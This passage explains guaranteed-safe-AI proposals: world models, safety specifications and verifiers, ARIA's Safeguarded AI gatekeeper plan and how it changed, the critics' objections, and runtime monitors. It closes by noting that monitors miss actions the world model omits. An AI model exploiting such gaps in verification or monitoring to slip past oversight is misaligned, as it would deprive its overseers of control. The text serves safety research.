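Some researchers want to extend this style of certification to much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. An interval model is a small example, in which the states and intervals are the world model, a minimum reward is the specification, and the robust model checker is the verifier.

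The British research agency ARIA set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a plan for a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions. The plan included £18 million for the machine learning needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had stopped that part because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the necessary abilities would appear without special funding.

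The current plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's new director, writes that international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now supports open-source tools that AI agents can use to build formal models and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with physical systems such as energy networks to follow. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The plan still includes models with imprecise probabilities, as well as monitors that compare observations with the model during use.

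Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world. He would rather work directly on identifying threats. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, he argues, accurate enough data about a particular situation would be very hard to obtain. He therefore expects no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

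*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection. It requires the model to cover only the future effects that matter for the specification, and it recommends overestimating the possible effects where details are unknown, as intervals do for uncertain probabilities. It also accepts guarantees short of certainty, but a weaker guarantee may still need a model that is nearly as complex. Showing that a DNA synthesis machine is even 50 percent likely to cause no harm might require most of the biology needed for a near-certain guarantee.

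Progress in automated proof does not settle the dispute. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. They have a great advantage over claims about the wider world because the rules for executing a program are known. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but says they "remain challenging to construct".

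The objection is therefore stronger for some systems than for others. For a firewall or a warehouse robot, engineers can list the relevant states, estimate the intervals and detect many errors with a monitor. For a highly capable AI that acts freely in the world, the main danger may be an action that the model doesn't include. Wider intervals don't cover a missing state, and a monitor can react to it only after the system has reached it.
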